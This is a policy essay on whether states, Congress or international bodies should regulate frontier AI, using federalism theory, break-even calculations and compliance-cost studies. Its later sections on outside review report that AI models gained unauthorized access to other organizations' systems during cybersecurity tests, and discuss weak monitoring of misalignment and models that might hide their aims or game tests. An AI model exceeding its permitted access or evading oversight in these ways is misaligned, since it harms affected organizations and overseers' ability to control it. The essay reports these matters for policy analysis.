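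*Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (Oates 2002) argues that a central government rarely sets a different limit for each place, though it could, because it doesn't know enough about what people in each place want and because voters expect equal treatment. Oates's rule of thumb is therefore to give each task to the lowest level of government whose territory covers both the benefits and the costs. Under the European Union's similar principle of subsidiarity, the EU should act only where its member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves.

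The argument for local choice mostly disappears for a catastrophe, because everyone faces the same risk. Two towns can choose different levels of arsenic, but California and Texas cannot choose different probabilities of human extinction, even though their residents may well disagree about how much risk is worth taking. In Jones's growth model, for example, people on half the average income would sometimes start an AI that the average American would refuse to start. Whoever sets the level of risk will therefore set it higher or lower than some people want.

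Many other uses of AI are closer to the drinking water case. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) mentions mortgage applications and self-driving cars, where states have long experience and local conditions vary. Someone can consistently want Congress to regulate frontier models and states to regulate almost everything else people do with AI.

### Spillovers

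A spillover is a cost or benefit of one jurisdiction's rule that falls on people outside it. Spillovers are the main reason to move a decision upwards, and their pattern matters as well as their size. With some kinds of air pollution, the damage depends on who lives downwind. With carbon dioxide, the place of emission makes no difference at all, and Oates writes this as

Q_i = f(E)

where Q_i is environmental quality in place i and E is the total of everyone's emissions. Some places may still suffer much more than others. The formula requires only that a tonne from one place does the same damage as a tonne from any other.

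Catastrophic risk from frontier models resembles the carbon dioxide case. If a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, the danger to people in Ohio or Belgium does not depend on whether the developer trained it in California or Texas. The analogy isn't perfect. A cut in California's emissions helps by the same amount whatever other states do, but the risk from AI may depend largely on the least careful developer, so making Californian developers careful may achieve little if a careless one elsewhere has an equally dangerous model. This is another reason to want a rule-maker with a wide reach.

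When everyone shares the same risk, the efficient standard is the one at which the added burden of making it slightly stricter equals the combined added benefit to everyone it protects. A state legislature has little reason to count the benefits to people who live elsewhere, so Oates assigns such problems to the central government.

However, larger spillovers do not always strengthen the case for central control. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) shows that if local governments provide more of something than a central government would, larger spillovers can narrow the gap between the two systems, because residents benefit more from what their neighbours do. The United States may be in that position. Congress has passed nothing comparable to the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and people in the other 47 states get whatever protection those laws provide.

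A spillover also justifies less federal power than people often suppose. In *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (1997), the legal scholar Richard Revesz accepts that pollution crossing state lines is a compelling reason for federal action, but only for action aimed at what crosses the line. Other federal laws, even strict ones, can make the cross-border problem worse. His example is the Clean Air Act of 1970, which limited the concentration of pollutants in each area's air. A state could meet the limit by having its factories build taller chimneys, which sent the pollution to its neighbours. The country had two chimneys more than 500 feet high in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. By the same reasoning, the potential for an AI catastrophe to cross state lines is a good argument for federal rules on frontier models, but not for preempting state laws on AI in schools.

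### Economies of scale

Central rules can also be cheaper. Fu and Phillips-Robins think this applies to the development of large general-purpose models. Developers spend heavily before they have any customers, spend little to serve each additional one, and build many products on the same model. Uniform rules save the most in such markets. They also expect federal agencies to attract scarce specialists more easily than states could, especially for weapons risks.

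Revesz complains that people who make this argument rarely offer much evidence. He finds it most plausible for research into how dangerous a pollutant is, because fifty states have no reason to repeat the same work. Centralizing the decision that follows, about what limit to set, saves much less. For AI, this suggests that a national body could test models and publish the results while states decided what to require of developers. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already evaluates models for national security risks, so some of this testing is national whatever happens to state law.

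Revesz also distinguishes rules about products from rules about how companies make them. If every state had its own rules for cars, manufacturers would have to build several versions, and the national market would break up. But a steel mill in Ohio and another in Indiana can obey different smoke limits and still sell identical steel. Most of the disputed AI duties, such as protecting a model from theft, testing it and publishing a safety protocol, concern how a developer works, so differing state rules look harmless.

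That conclusion does not automatically extend to AI laws, because they apply differently from smoke limits. SB 1047 would have covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it trained its models. If several states write laws this way, all of their rules apply to the same training run, as if Ohio and Indiana could both regulate the same mill. The developer then has to meet the strictest rule on each point and file separate paperwork with each state. This need not be very expensive if one state's rules are stricter than another's, since meeting the stricter rules satisfies both. The problem is worse if the rules conflict.

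### States as laboratories

State governments can try out policies that Congress later adopts or avoids. Oates doubts that the United States would have started its successful national system for trading sulphur emissions in 1990 if states and cities had not experimented with emissions trading first.

Something similar has happened with AI. Bullock found that the Great American AI Act, the federal draft of June 2026, took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53. By then, experience had also shown that SB 53 has no realistic way to make developers publish a good safety framework. Elon Musk's xAI had complied with a document that described its precautions only briefly and in general terms. The federal draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for such documents.

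States cannot find out by experiment whether a law prevents catastrophes. Researchers can compare asthma rates in a state that limits smoke with those in a state that doesn't, but they cannot compare extinction risk in California and Texas, because the two states share it. States can still learn how much a rule costs, whether companies obey it, and whether the documents companies produce are useful. Those findings are worth having, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about the most important number in the break-even test.

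### The race to the bottom

Many people distrust state regulation because they expect states to compete for employers by weakening their rules. If Nevada relaxes its standard, California has to follow or lose jobs, and both states may end up with the same companies as before but less protection.

Revesz attacked this argument in 1992 and defended his attack five years later. He points out that a state competing for factories is selling the right to locate there, and that people normally think competition between sellers is good. He relies on a model by Oates and Robert Schwab, in which many small jurisdictions try to attract capital by choosing a tax rate and an environmental standard. A new factory raises residents' wages and dirties their air. Each jurisdiction tightens its standard until a little more clean air is worth exactly what residents would lose in wages. It has no reason to loosen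 its standard further to undercut a neighbour, because its own residents would breathe the dirtier air. Competition therefore leads every jurisdiction to the efficient standard.

The model needs strong assumptions, and Oates himself says that more realistic ones often produce standards that are too lax. For instance, a state that can raise money only by taxing capital has an extra reason to please factory owners. Revesz replies that departures from the model can also make standards too strict. A company with market power can extract rules that are too lax, which calls for a federal floor, but a state with market power can impose rules that are too strict, which calls for a federal ceiling. Competition alone therefore does not justify either. He also argues that if Congress stops states from competing through environmental rules, they will compete through something else, such as lower taxes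 or weaker protection for workers.

American evidence on pollution gives little support to the idea of a race to the bottom. In the 1980s the Reagan administration handed several environmental responsibilities back to the states, and none of the three studies that Oates reviews found that this set off such a race. One found that states spent more on controlling pollution than their earlier behaviour predicted. Another, covering a longer period, found that states raised this spending when their neighbours did but did not cut it when their neighbours were lax. Particulate pollution also began falling in the late 1940s, long before the federal law of 1970.

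I would not expect this evidence to transfer fully to frontier models.

 </br>

In the Oates and Schwab model, a jurisdiction that accepts a dangerous factory suffers the damage itself. A state that attracted an AI developer with lax rules would bear only a small part of the risk of a catastrophe. Revesz would call this a spillover rather than a race, a distinction he insists on because the two need different remedies. Market power also matters more than in the pollution cases. Frontier developers are few, which helps them bargain for lax rules, but California's market is too large for them to give up easily, which helps the state impose strict ones. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger. So far California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency rules that Bullock describes as substantially identical, which looks more like imitation than undercutting. But those rules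 are light, so a state would gain little by undercutting them.

### The case for an international rule-maker

Oates's rule of thumb gives a task to the lowest level of government that covers its benefits and costs. He classes climate change and the loss of the ozone layer as global problems that need a global solution. An AI catastrophe that could kill everyone belongs in the same class, and this is the main theoretical argument for an international rule-maker, although there is no world government to take on the task.

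Countries would have to reach an agreement instead. Revesz explains why American states seldom do this even for air pollution. They do not agree on who starts with the right to pollute, they have no accepted way to calculate how much one state's emissions pollute another's air, and the affected states differ from one pollution source to the next. The parties to an AI agreement would be easier to identify, because extinction would affect every country and only a few have frontier developers. But the harm would be harder to measure. Atmospheric scientists can at least model where smoke goes, whereas nobody can convert a developer's security practices into a yearly probability of death in another country.

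Agreement is more likely when each country endangers the other. Two countries on the same lake can each promise to pollute less, and neither has to pay the other. When a river carries pollution from one country to another, the country upstream gains nothing from cleaning up unless somebody compensates it. The United States and China both have advanced AI developers, so they resemble the countries on the lake. Most other countries resemble the country downstream and would have to offer something else in return for greater safety, such as access to their markets. The European Union has a much larger market to offer than Belgium does alone.

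A single worldwide standard would also have drawbacks. Oates describes simulations in which separate standards work better than a uniform central one, even when pollution crosses borders, if the jurisdictions differ greatly and initial pollution is not too high. Countries differ more than American states do, so an international body might do best to agree on a few limits that matter to everyone and leave the rest to national governments.

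### A rule-maker that counts only its own residents

The theory of spillovers can be combined with the break-even test to estimate how far a government's choice would differ from the best one. Let s be the share of a standard's cost that falls on a government's own residents, and n its share of the lives at risk. If it ignores everyone else, it compares a cost of s × C with a benefit of Δp × n × L. It will therefore want the standard only if the risk reduction exceeds

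(s / n) × (C / L)

which is the national break-even multiplied by the government's share of the cost and divided by its share of the lives.

In the earlier example, a $30 billion standard guarded against a catastrophe that would kill every American, and the national break-even was about 7 in a million a year. A state of 39 million people, about the population of California, has 11.5% of the country's people.

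| Rule-maker | Share of cost | Share of lives | Break-even risk reduction per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100% | 100% | 7 in a million |
| State of 39 million | 100% | 11.5% | 59 in a million |
| State of 39 million | 11.5% | 11.5% | 7 in a million |
| State of 39 million | 10% | 11.5% | 6 in a million |

A state that bore the whole cost would be much too lax. It would reject a standard that cut the yearly risk by 30 in a million, even though the benefit to the country would be more than four times the cost. A state that bore a tenth of the cost would be slightly too strict. It would accept a standard that cut the risk by 6.5 in a million, even though the cost to the country would slightly exceed the benefit.

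The best standard is the same in every row because its calculation uses the total cost and all the lives, regardless of which government decides. The formula measures how far each rule-maker would miss the best standard, which requires working out that standard first. In this respect, the substantive question has to come before the jurisdictional one.

The two kinds of error are also unequal in practice. Suppose the first $10 billion a year spent on safety would cut the yearly risk by 40 in a million, the next $10 billion by 10, the next by 3 and the next by 1. Each step is worthwhile for the country as a whole if it cuts the risk by at least 2.3 in a million, so the best standard costs $30 billion a year. The state that bears the whole cost needs each step to cut the risk by nearly 20 in a million, so it stops at $10 billion. The state that bears a tenth of the cost needs a cut of only about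 2 in a million, so it chooses the same $30 billion standard that is best for the country.

Nobody has measured what share of the cost California would bear. If developers passed the whole cost on to customers spread evenly across the country, California's share would equal its share of the population, 11.5%, and it would choose the standard that is best for the country. Lost innovation is probably spread similarly, since people everywhere would have used the delayed products. Lost jobs and tax revenue would fall more heavily on California. Its share is therefore likely to be above 11.5% but well below the whole, which would lead it to set a standard that is somewhat too lax.

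Smaller disasters can produce much larger errors because they happen in a particular place. For an attack that kills a million people, the national break-even for the same standard was about 0.23 percentage points a year. If all the victims lived in one state and that state bore a tenth of the cost, its break-even would be a tenth of the national figure, and the state would be far too strict. If all the victims lived elsewhere, the state would refuse to pay anything.

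The same shares determine whether a floor or a ceiling is better. A floor helps when states bear more of the cost than of the danger, and a ceiling helps when they bear less. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that one of Congress's main reasons for preempting state law is to restrain outlier states, which effectively impose their preferences on the rest of the country. This makes sense if the outlier has pushed most of the cost onto other people. But a state can also be an outlier because the others are too lax, and then a ceiling would remove the best law in the country.

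National governments make the same kind of error. The United States has about 4% of the world's people. If it bore the whole cost of a standard against extinction, and every life were valued at $13 million, its break-even would be about 24 times that of a world government. If lives were instead valued by what people would pay to protect them, which rises with income, the factor would be roughly four, because the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. Foreign customers would also bear some of the cost, which narrows the gap further.

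Legislatures do not follow the formula closely. California's legislature passed SB 1047 even though the state is home to much of the industry. Voters may care about people in other states, and politicians respond to organised groups as well as to residents' interests. Revesz considers the common argument that a few companies with a lot at stake will defeat many residents who each have little at stake. He points out that this could happen in Washington too, so anyone who wants to move a decision there has to show that the federal result would be better, not just that the state result is bad.

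### Whether the same standard works equally well everywhere

In *Imperfect Alternatives*, the legal scholar Neil Komesar makes a similar demand of the whole study of law and public policy. He argues that most approaches assume the right policy follows from the right goals. They neglect the question of which institution can best pursue those goals, which he considers just as important. He compares the market, the political process and the courts, but the argument extends to levels of government. Two people may agree on how much risk to accept and still disagree about the law, because one trusts a federal agency and the other trusts juries.

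His argument doesn't affect the logical claim, since he treats goals and institutions as different things. It does weaken the claim that one can judge a standard before choosing the rule-maker, to the extent that the same wording produces different results under different rule-makers. But people still need a goal before they can say which institution serves it best.

Bullock's example is a law passed in Illinois that requires frontier developers to have outside audits in line with accepted auditing standards. AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, so he expects auditors to compete to be the least troublesome. A regulator could prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules, revocable licences, and minimum requirements for each audit. The Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to write such rules, while the Great American AI Act would have given that power to CAISI. Bullock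 thinks the law is well designed and blames the problem on Illinois's limited capacity to run a complicated programme for technology companies based in other states.

Part of this difference comes from how the laws are written. Illinois could amend its law to let an agency write rules, and New York's RAISE Act already gives the state's Department of Financial Services some power to do so. For practical and constitutional reasons, Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could use this power as rigorously as the Commerce Department could. That is plausible, but it is still a forecast, because the agencies have hardly started this work.

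A state agency with less capacity might still achieve more than a federal one if it takes the job seriously and the federal agency doesn't. Bullock notes that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety. The federal draft also did not make clear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's precautions inadequate.

The choice of agency is more likely to change whether a standard is worthwhile when the standard is close to breaking even. Suppose that audits would cut the yearly risk of extinction by 10 in a million under a competent agency and by 5 in a million under a weak one. If they cost $30 billion a year, they would be worthwhile only under the competent agency. If they cost $100 million a year, the funding the federal draft would have authorised for CAISI, they would break even at a reduction of about 0.02 in a million, so they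 would be well worth it under either agency. At that cost, Bullock's argument would be a reason to prefer the federal agency, but not a reason to delay deciding whether audits are a good idea.

It does more damage when the question is how strict or complicated a standard should be. A government with few experts may do better with a simple duty to publish than with a demanding test that it cannot check. The best standard for Illinois could differ from the best standard for Congress, even if the two agreed on how much risk to accept. An analyst can estimate the value of reducing the risk without naming a government, but has to name one before settling the standard's details.

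Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, object on different grounds. They write mainly about governments' own use of algorithms, and argue that the people subject to such power must authorise it through their representatives. They deny that companies' worldwide compliance with European law makes that law legitimate, since companies comply to avoid fines. A Texan could make a similar complaint about a model that a developer altered to satisfy California. If consent is part of what makes a standard good, nobody can fully judge the standard without knowing who will enact it. But it seems clearer to treat consent as a reason to choose one rule-maker over another, because a safety test detects dangerous models equally well without it.

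### State laws that push Congress to act

*Against Preemption*, by the legal scholar Roderick Hills (2007), bears more on the political claim, that legislators can decide the two questions in separate steps. Hills argues that courts should be reluctant to conclude that a federal law displaces state law, because state regulation can push Congress to take up subjects it would otherwise avoid. Congress represents a large and varied population, so its members tend to avoid divisive subjects, leave them to agencies and concentrate on helping constituents. When state politicians regulate businesses, those businesses can get the subject onto Congress's agenda, because they have the money and persistence to press for a federal law to replace the state ones. This argument does not depend on whether the state laws are good.

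Hills thinks that businesses have a steadier interest in seeking preemption than their opponents have in resisting it. If courts preserve state laws unless Congress clearly displaces them, businesses have to ask for preemption openly, which leads to public debate. If courts readily displace state laws, businesses can stay quiet and Congress can keep avoiding the issue. *Living Under Someone Else's Law*, in the journal Democracy, likewise describes spillovers between states as a way to fill the gap left by an inactive Congress. In Oates's theory, a state law that imposes costs on outsiders is inefficient, but those outsiders are the people most likely to demand a national rule.

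The origins of the Great American AI Act partly fit Hills's account. According to Bullock, Jay Obernolte had supported the moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat to cosponsor a bill preempting state AI laws. He got one by accepting substantial federal duties for developers. Without state laws to preempt, he would have had less reason to make that bargain. But a frightening new model can also put AI on Congress's agenda, without any action by the states. Obernolte's partner, Lori Trahan, wrote that she was motivated by Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

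If Hills is right, the political claim is hard to defend, because a decision about who may regulate changes what Congress later requires. A moratorium on state laws would also remove much of the pressure for a federal standard. His argument has little effect on the other two claims. The best federal standard would be the same, but an assessment of a state law should include its effect on Congress, because a mediocre state law might be worth passing if it led to a good federal one.

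The argument has a serious weakness as a defence of state AI laws, because it explains why Congress takes up a subject but not why Congress would then legislate well. Businesses that dislike state laws would usually prefer preemption with no federal standard to replace those laws, and the 2025 moratorium came close to giving them that. State laws improve the federal standard only if someone in Congress can block preemption until its supporters offer something in return.

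### Choosing a rule-maker's future standards

A law that gives authority to one government also affects rules that nobody has written yet. This was Bullock's main objection to the preemption in the Great American AI Act, which would have stopped states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. He expected the risks to grow and become harder to deny, so that states would pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that were politically impossible in 2026. Preemption would block those laws as well as the existing ones. Since states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, he feared the country would be stuck with a framework that was good for 2026 and inadequate later.

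Comparing the current texts can therefore give the wrong answer. Suppose a federal standard would cut risk by 10 in a million in each of three years, while state laws would cut it by 5 in the first year, 12 in the second and 20 in the third. The federal standard is twice as good when Congress votes on it, but over the three years it would remove 30 in a million and the state laws would remove 37. These figures are invented, and a supporter of preemption could just as easily suppose that the later state laws would be expensive and useless. Either way, the vote depends on a forecast of what each government will do, as well as the merits of the current rules.

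Bullock also argues that Congress should start building federal regulatory capacity now, even if the first rules do little. He thinks AI may become a grave matter of national security within ten years, and possibly within two. In his view, only the federal government could then do the serious regulatory work, and an agency cannot acquire the necessary expertise in a few months. He still wants to leave room for the states, so he objected to the breadth of the preemption and not to the federal framework.

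The uncertainty should also worry people who want light rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that critics accuse two national regulators, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration, of slowing innovation far more than safety requires. A single national regulator can hold up a product for the whole country. A company that supports preemption because the current federal draft is undemanding may be helping to create an agency that later blocks its models.

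People can still judge a particular standard on its merits. But a government shouldn't get permanent authority just because it currently offers the best standard. These points also weaken the political claim, because legislators who vote on preemption are voting partly on standards they haven't seen.

They can reduce the problem by giving up less state authority. A federal floor lets Congress set a minimum standard now and leaves states free to respond to later dangers, but it doesn't prevent future state rules that are too strict. Bullock would have considered it reasonable to preempt only the state laws that the federal framework directly replaced, such as those on audits and incident reports. An expiry date also helps, but three years is a long time in this industry. Fu and Phillips-Robins advise Congress to divide authority in stages and revisit the boundary as the technology changes,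 as it has often done before. That advice depends on Congress being able to act again when it needs to, which Hills and Bullock both doubt.

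## Measured costs of strict rules and of several rule-makers

A company that complains about a "patchwork" of state AI laws may be objecting to either of two costs. The stringency cost is the cost of doing what a rule requires, such as testing a model or protecting it from theft, and a single national rule would impose it too. The duplication cost arises only because several governments' rules differ. A company's stringency cost equals what it would pay under a single law containing the strictest version of every requirement now in force, and its duplication cost is anything it actually pays beyond that.

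### Three similar laws and one strict one

Suppose a state makes AI developers publish a safety protocol and report incidents. This costs each developer $10 million a year, mostly for the staff who run the tests and write the documents. Two more states then pass nearly identical laws. The developer does the same work as before and spends another $200,000 a year per extra state on lawyers and separate filings. Congress, meanwhile, considers a strict law with outside audits and government tests before every release, which would cost each developer $500 million a year. (All these figures are invented.)

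| Rules in force | Stringency cost | Duplication cost | Total per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state law | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Three nearly identical state laws | $10 million | $0.4 million | $10.4 million |
| Fifty nearly identical state laws | $10 million | $9.8 million | $19.8 million |
| One strict national law | $500 million | $0 | $500 million |

Replacing the three state laws with an identical federal one would save about 4% of the cost. Replacing them with the strict national law would also leave a single set of rules, but it would multiply the cost by almost fifty. The strict law could still be the better choice. If it bound ten developers, it would cost $5 billion a year, and by the earlier test it would break even if it cut the yearly probability of extinction by about 1 in a million.

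Duplication becomes expensive when many states legislate or when their rules conflict. If one state requires developers to publish test results that another requires them to keep secret, no single set of documents would satisfy both, and a developer might have to leave one of the markets. The transparency rules of California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical, so they seem closer to the three-state row. Illinois also requires audits, but their cost is mostly a cost of strict rules, because a federal audit requirement would cost about as much.

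*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls harmonization between states critical to reducing the burden on developers. That is plausible if fifty states have their own laws, but less so if only three do. An estimate of what SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law costs would help here only if it separated the work the laws share from the extra paperwork each one adds. Likewise, if a developer already tests its models for California, the EU's duties on general-purpose models add only the cost of whatever they require beyond those tests.

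### What one national rule did to innovation in France

Compliance budgets don't include the loss from products that companies never develop because of the rules. The best measurement of that loss cited here comes from French labour law, which a single national government sets. Many French companies stay just below 50 employees, the size at which they have to create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative.

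Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023) found in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* that the share of companies that innovate falls sharply just below this threshold. That could have other causes, so they also looked at companies whose export markets happened to grow. Companies usually innovate more when their markets grow, but companies with just under 50 employees responded much less, apparently because expanding would have brought them under the extra rules.

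Aghion and colleagues fitted a growth model to these data and estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits. In their model, the rules cut innovation by about 5.7%, which lowers yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%, and reduce welfare by the equivalent of at least 2.2% of consumption. The same percentage loss in the United States would be about $300 billion a year, using Jones's figure of $40,000 for average consumption. That is ten times the cost of the standard in the earlier break-even example, and preventing extinction would justify it only if the yearly probability of extinction fell by about 68 in a million.

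A frontier AI law would probably cost far less, because it would bind only a few developers, whereas the French rules bind every company above the threshold. The drop in innovation near 50 employees is also more certain than the 5.7% figure, which depends on the model. Even so, the result suggests that a standard can cost more than companies spend on compliance, and that a threshold can discourage companies approaching it. Under SB 1047, a developer planning to spend $95 million on training would have had a reason not to spend $105 million, and a federal law with the same threshold would create the same incentive.

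The French rules reduced only incremental innovation. Companies near the threshold that did innovate aimed for something big enough to justify the extra burden. If that pattern held for AI, ambitious research might suffer little. But Aghion and colleagues cite an earlier study by Griffith and Macartney, which compared multinational companies' subsidiaries in different countries and found that strict employment protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation. Because these findings conflict, I doubt that either is a safe guide to frontier research.

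### The GDPR and missing apps

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, strengthened people's rights over their personal data. It was also meant to harmonize the member states' privacy laws, so any harm it did to innovation is hard to blame on differences between those laws.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They conclude that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to exit and cut the rate of new launches by 47.2%. The loss of new apps matters more in their analysis, because developers can't predict which apps will succeed. The number of apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell nearly as much as the number of launches. They estimate that in the long run consumers would lose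 32% of the value they get from apps. This estimate measures only losses, so it leaves out the benefits of privacy.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argue that Google caused much of the exit. Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time, and its store lost 116,654 apps on one day in late March 2018, about two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps over the quarters after the law took effect, and had lost nearly as many before. Europe generated less than 18% of the revenue in Google's store, so it would be surprising if a European law drove out a third of the apps worldwide.

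This is a serious problem for the exit figure but less so for the 32%, which Janßen and colleagues derive from the fall in new apps. Kollnig and Binns suggest that Google's stricter reviews and new search methods explain that fall too, but new entries also halved in Apple's store, where Google's changes didn't apply. The 32% estimate still lacks a comparison group, because the GDPR covers any company that handles Europeans' data and so left few apps unaffected. Entry also began to fall before the law took effect, perhaps because developers anticipated it or because the market was cooling for some other reason.

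Some of the burden was real. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. But a single programmer can build an app, while a frontier model needs an enormous budget. A safety law with a high threshold exempts most newcomers, so the "lost generation" effect should be much smaller, unless the law also restricts the models newcomers build their products on.

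### The trillion-dollar patchwork

The best-known estimate of the cost of having many rule-makers also comes from privacy law. Castro, Dascoli and Diebold (2022), in *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, estimate that fifty state laws could impose out-of-state costs of more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion on small businesses. They wrote for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants a single federal privacy law. Their model starts from how much earnings in a state's industries change after it passes a privacy law (ITIF, *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More*, 2022). It also uses a score for how restrictive the laws are.

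This method does not isolate the cost of duplication. A strict privacy law can reduce earnings even if it is the only one in the country, and an "out-of-state" cost can arise even when laws don't differ. A Texas shop that must delete Californians' data on request bears an out-of-state cost under California's law, but a federal right to deletion would cost it at least as much. The trillion dollars would be a saving from uniformity only if the federal law cost these businesses almost nothing. ITIF itself warns, in *Maintaining a Light-Touch Approach to Data Protection in the United States* (Johnson and Castro, 2022), that an American version of the GDPR would impose significant costs on businesses and consumers.

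The estimate also extrapolates from very few laws. When ITIF published it, only a handful of states, including California, Colorado and Virginia, had passed comprehensive privacy laws or begun to. Four years later there were twenty, most of them following Virginia's model, according to Crenshaw (2026), who handles technology policy at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. So far, states have copied each other much more than a scenario of fifty separate laws implies. Crenshaw wants a federal law, but he blames significant compliance costs on stricter outliers such as California and Maryland, so his complaint is mainly about strictness.

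Even if the figure of $100 billion a year were right for privacy laws, it would be a poor guide to the cost of regulating a few frontier AI developers, because it is spread over all the ordinary businesses that hold customers' data. In *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong*, Castro predicts "enormous compliance burdens" from fifty AI rulebooks but gives no figure. He argues that small companies would suffer most, since large ones can hire the lawyers. This is a good argument about laws on everyday uses of AI, but frontier laws that cover only the largest developers mostly avoid burdening small companies.

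### What outside review has found

The benefits are harder to measure than the costs, since no experiment can show whether a rule prevents catastrophes. Bommasani and colleagues favour public disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting, based partly on the history of consumer products and energy. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of their project's three leaders. Researchers can observe whether outsiders notice things that a developer missed or misjudged, which is an intermediate step towards preventing harm.

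METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. In May, METR (2026) considered Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but later tests and experience with the model persuaded it.

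The October review covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and did not trust the report's methods to detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

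That last finding matters for what a standard should require, because a duty to publish would have given the public the more reassuring version, while a reviewer with access to the internal report could see the difference. The review is modest evidence, though. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it did not redact anything.

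Preparing for outside review can also expose mistakes. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Without METR's involvement, the fourth incident might have gone unnoticed for longer.

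Disclosure has revealed other lapses. A commentary on Anthropic's second risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company admitted to an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to screen for chemical and biological misuse, and raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Such admissions are useful to regulators and other developers, but Anthropic was willing to report bad news about itself, and a less candid company might not be.

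### The limits of voluntary review

All of these reviews depended on Anthropic's cooperation. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its published criticisms suggest that it isn't simply a friendly reviewer, but it can't stop a release. A law could give reviewers a right of access, though its effect would depend on the government enforcing it, as in Bullock's comparison of Illinois with the Commerce Department.

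Secrecy limits what the public learns even from a thorough review. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but readers then have to trust METR's judgment. For example, in the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

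Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and that training may have taught models to do well on the existing tests. AI auditors often lack accepted rules like those accountants use to check a company's books. Lofgren raised essentially the same objection to SB 1047. The objection is stronger against requiring models to pass an audit before release than against giving auditors access, because outsiders can find a miscounted survey or a missed incident without an agreed measure of catastrophic risk.

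### From finding errors to preventing a catastrophe

An outside review reduces the risk only if a developer is wrong about a dangerous model, the reviewer notices, and somebody acts in time. Suppose the yearly chance that a developer is wrong about a model that would otherwise cause human extinction is 1 in 1,000, and the other two steps each have a 20% chance. Reviews would then cut the yearly probability of extinction by 40 in a million. Reviews costing $100 million a year break even at a yearly reduction of 0.02 in a million, so they would still be worthwhile if all three guesses were ten times too high, but not if the first probability were one in a billion.

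METR's work is evidence only about the second number, and it is weak evidence because a reviewer who catches small errors could still miss a model that hides its aims. The evidence on the wider trade-off is similarly uneven.

| Input | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life | Estimates based on people's choices about small risks |
| Innovation lost to strict rules | Measured for French labour law, disputed for the GDPR, a guess for frontier AI |
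| Duplication cost | Extrapolated for privacy law, a guess for AI |
| Ability of reviewers to find errors | A few cases, mostly at one developer |
| Yearly probability of catastrophe | Expert opinion |
| Amount by which a standard cuts that probability | A guess |

The duplication cost is the easiest guess to replace with a measurement, because developers could record what they spend on each extra state's rules. That would help Congress decide how much a single set of rules is worth, but not how strict the rules should be. Strictness depends mostly on the last two rows, where reasonable people's estimates can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

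## Comparing the duties in state, federal and European texts

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted rules for frontier models, and members of Congress have drafted several more. These are enough texts to check whether the level of government determines what a law requires. If it does, laws should differ between levels but not within one. If instead the right strictness depends mostly on guesses about risk, lawmakers in Sacramento, Washington and Brussels who make similar guesses should write similar laws, and two members of Congress who make different guesses should write different ones.

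### Five texts side by side

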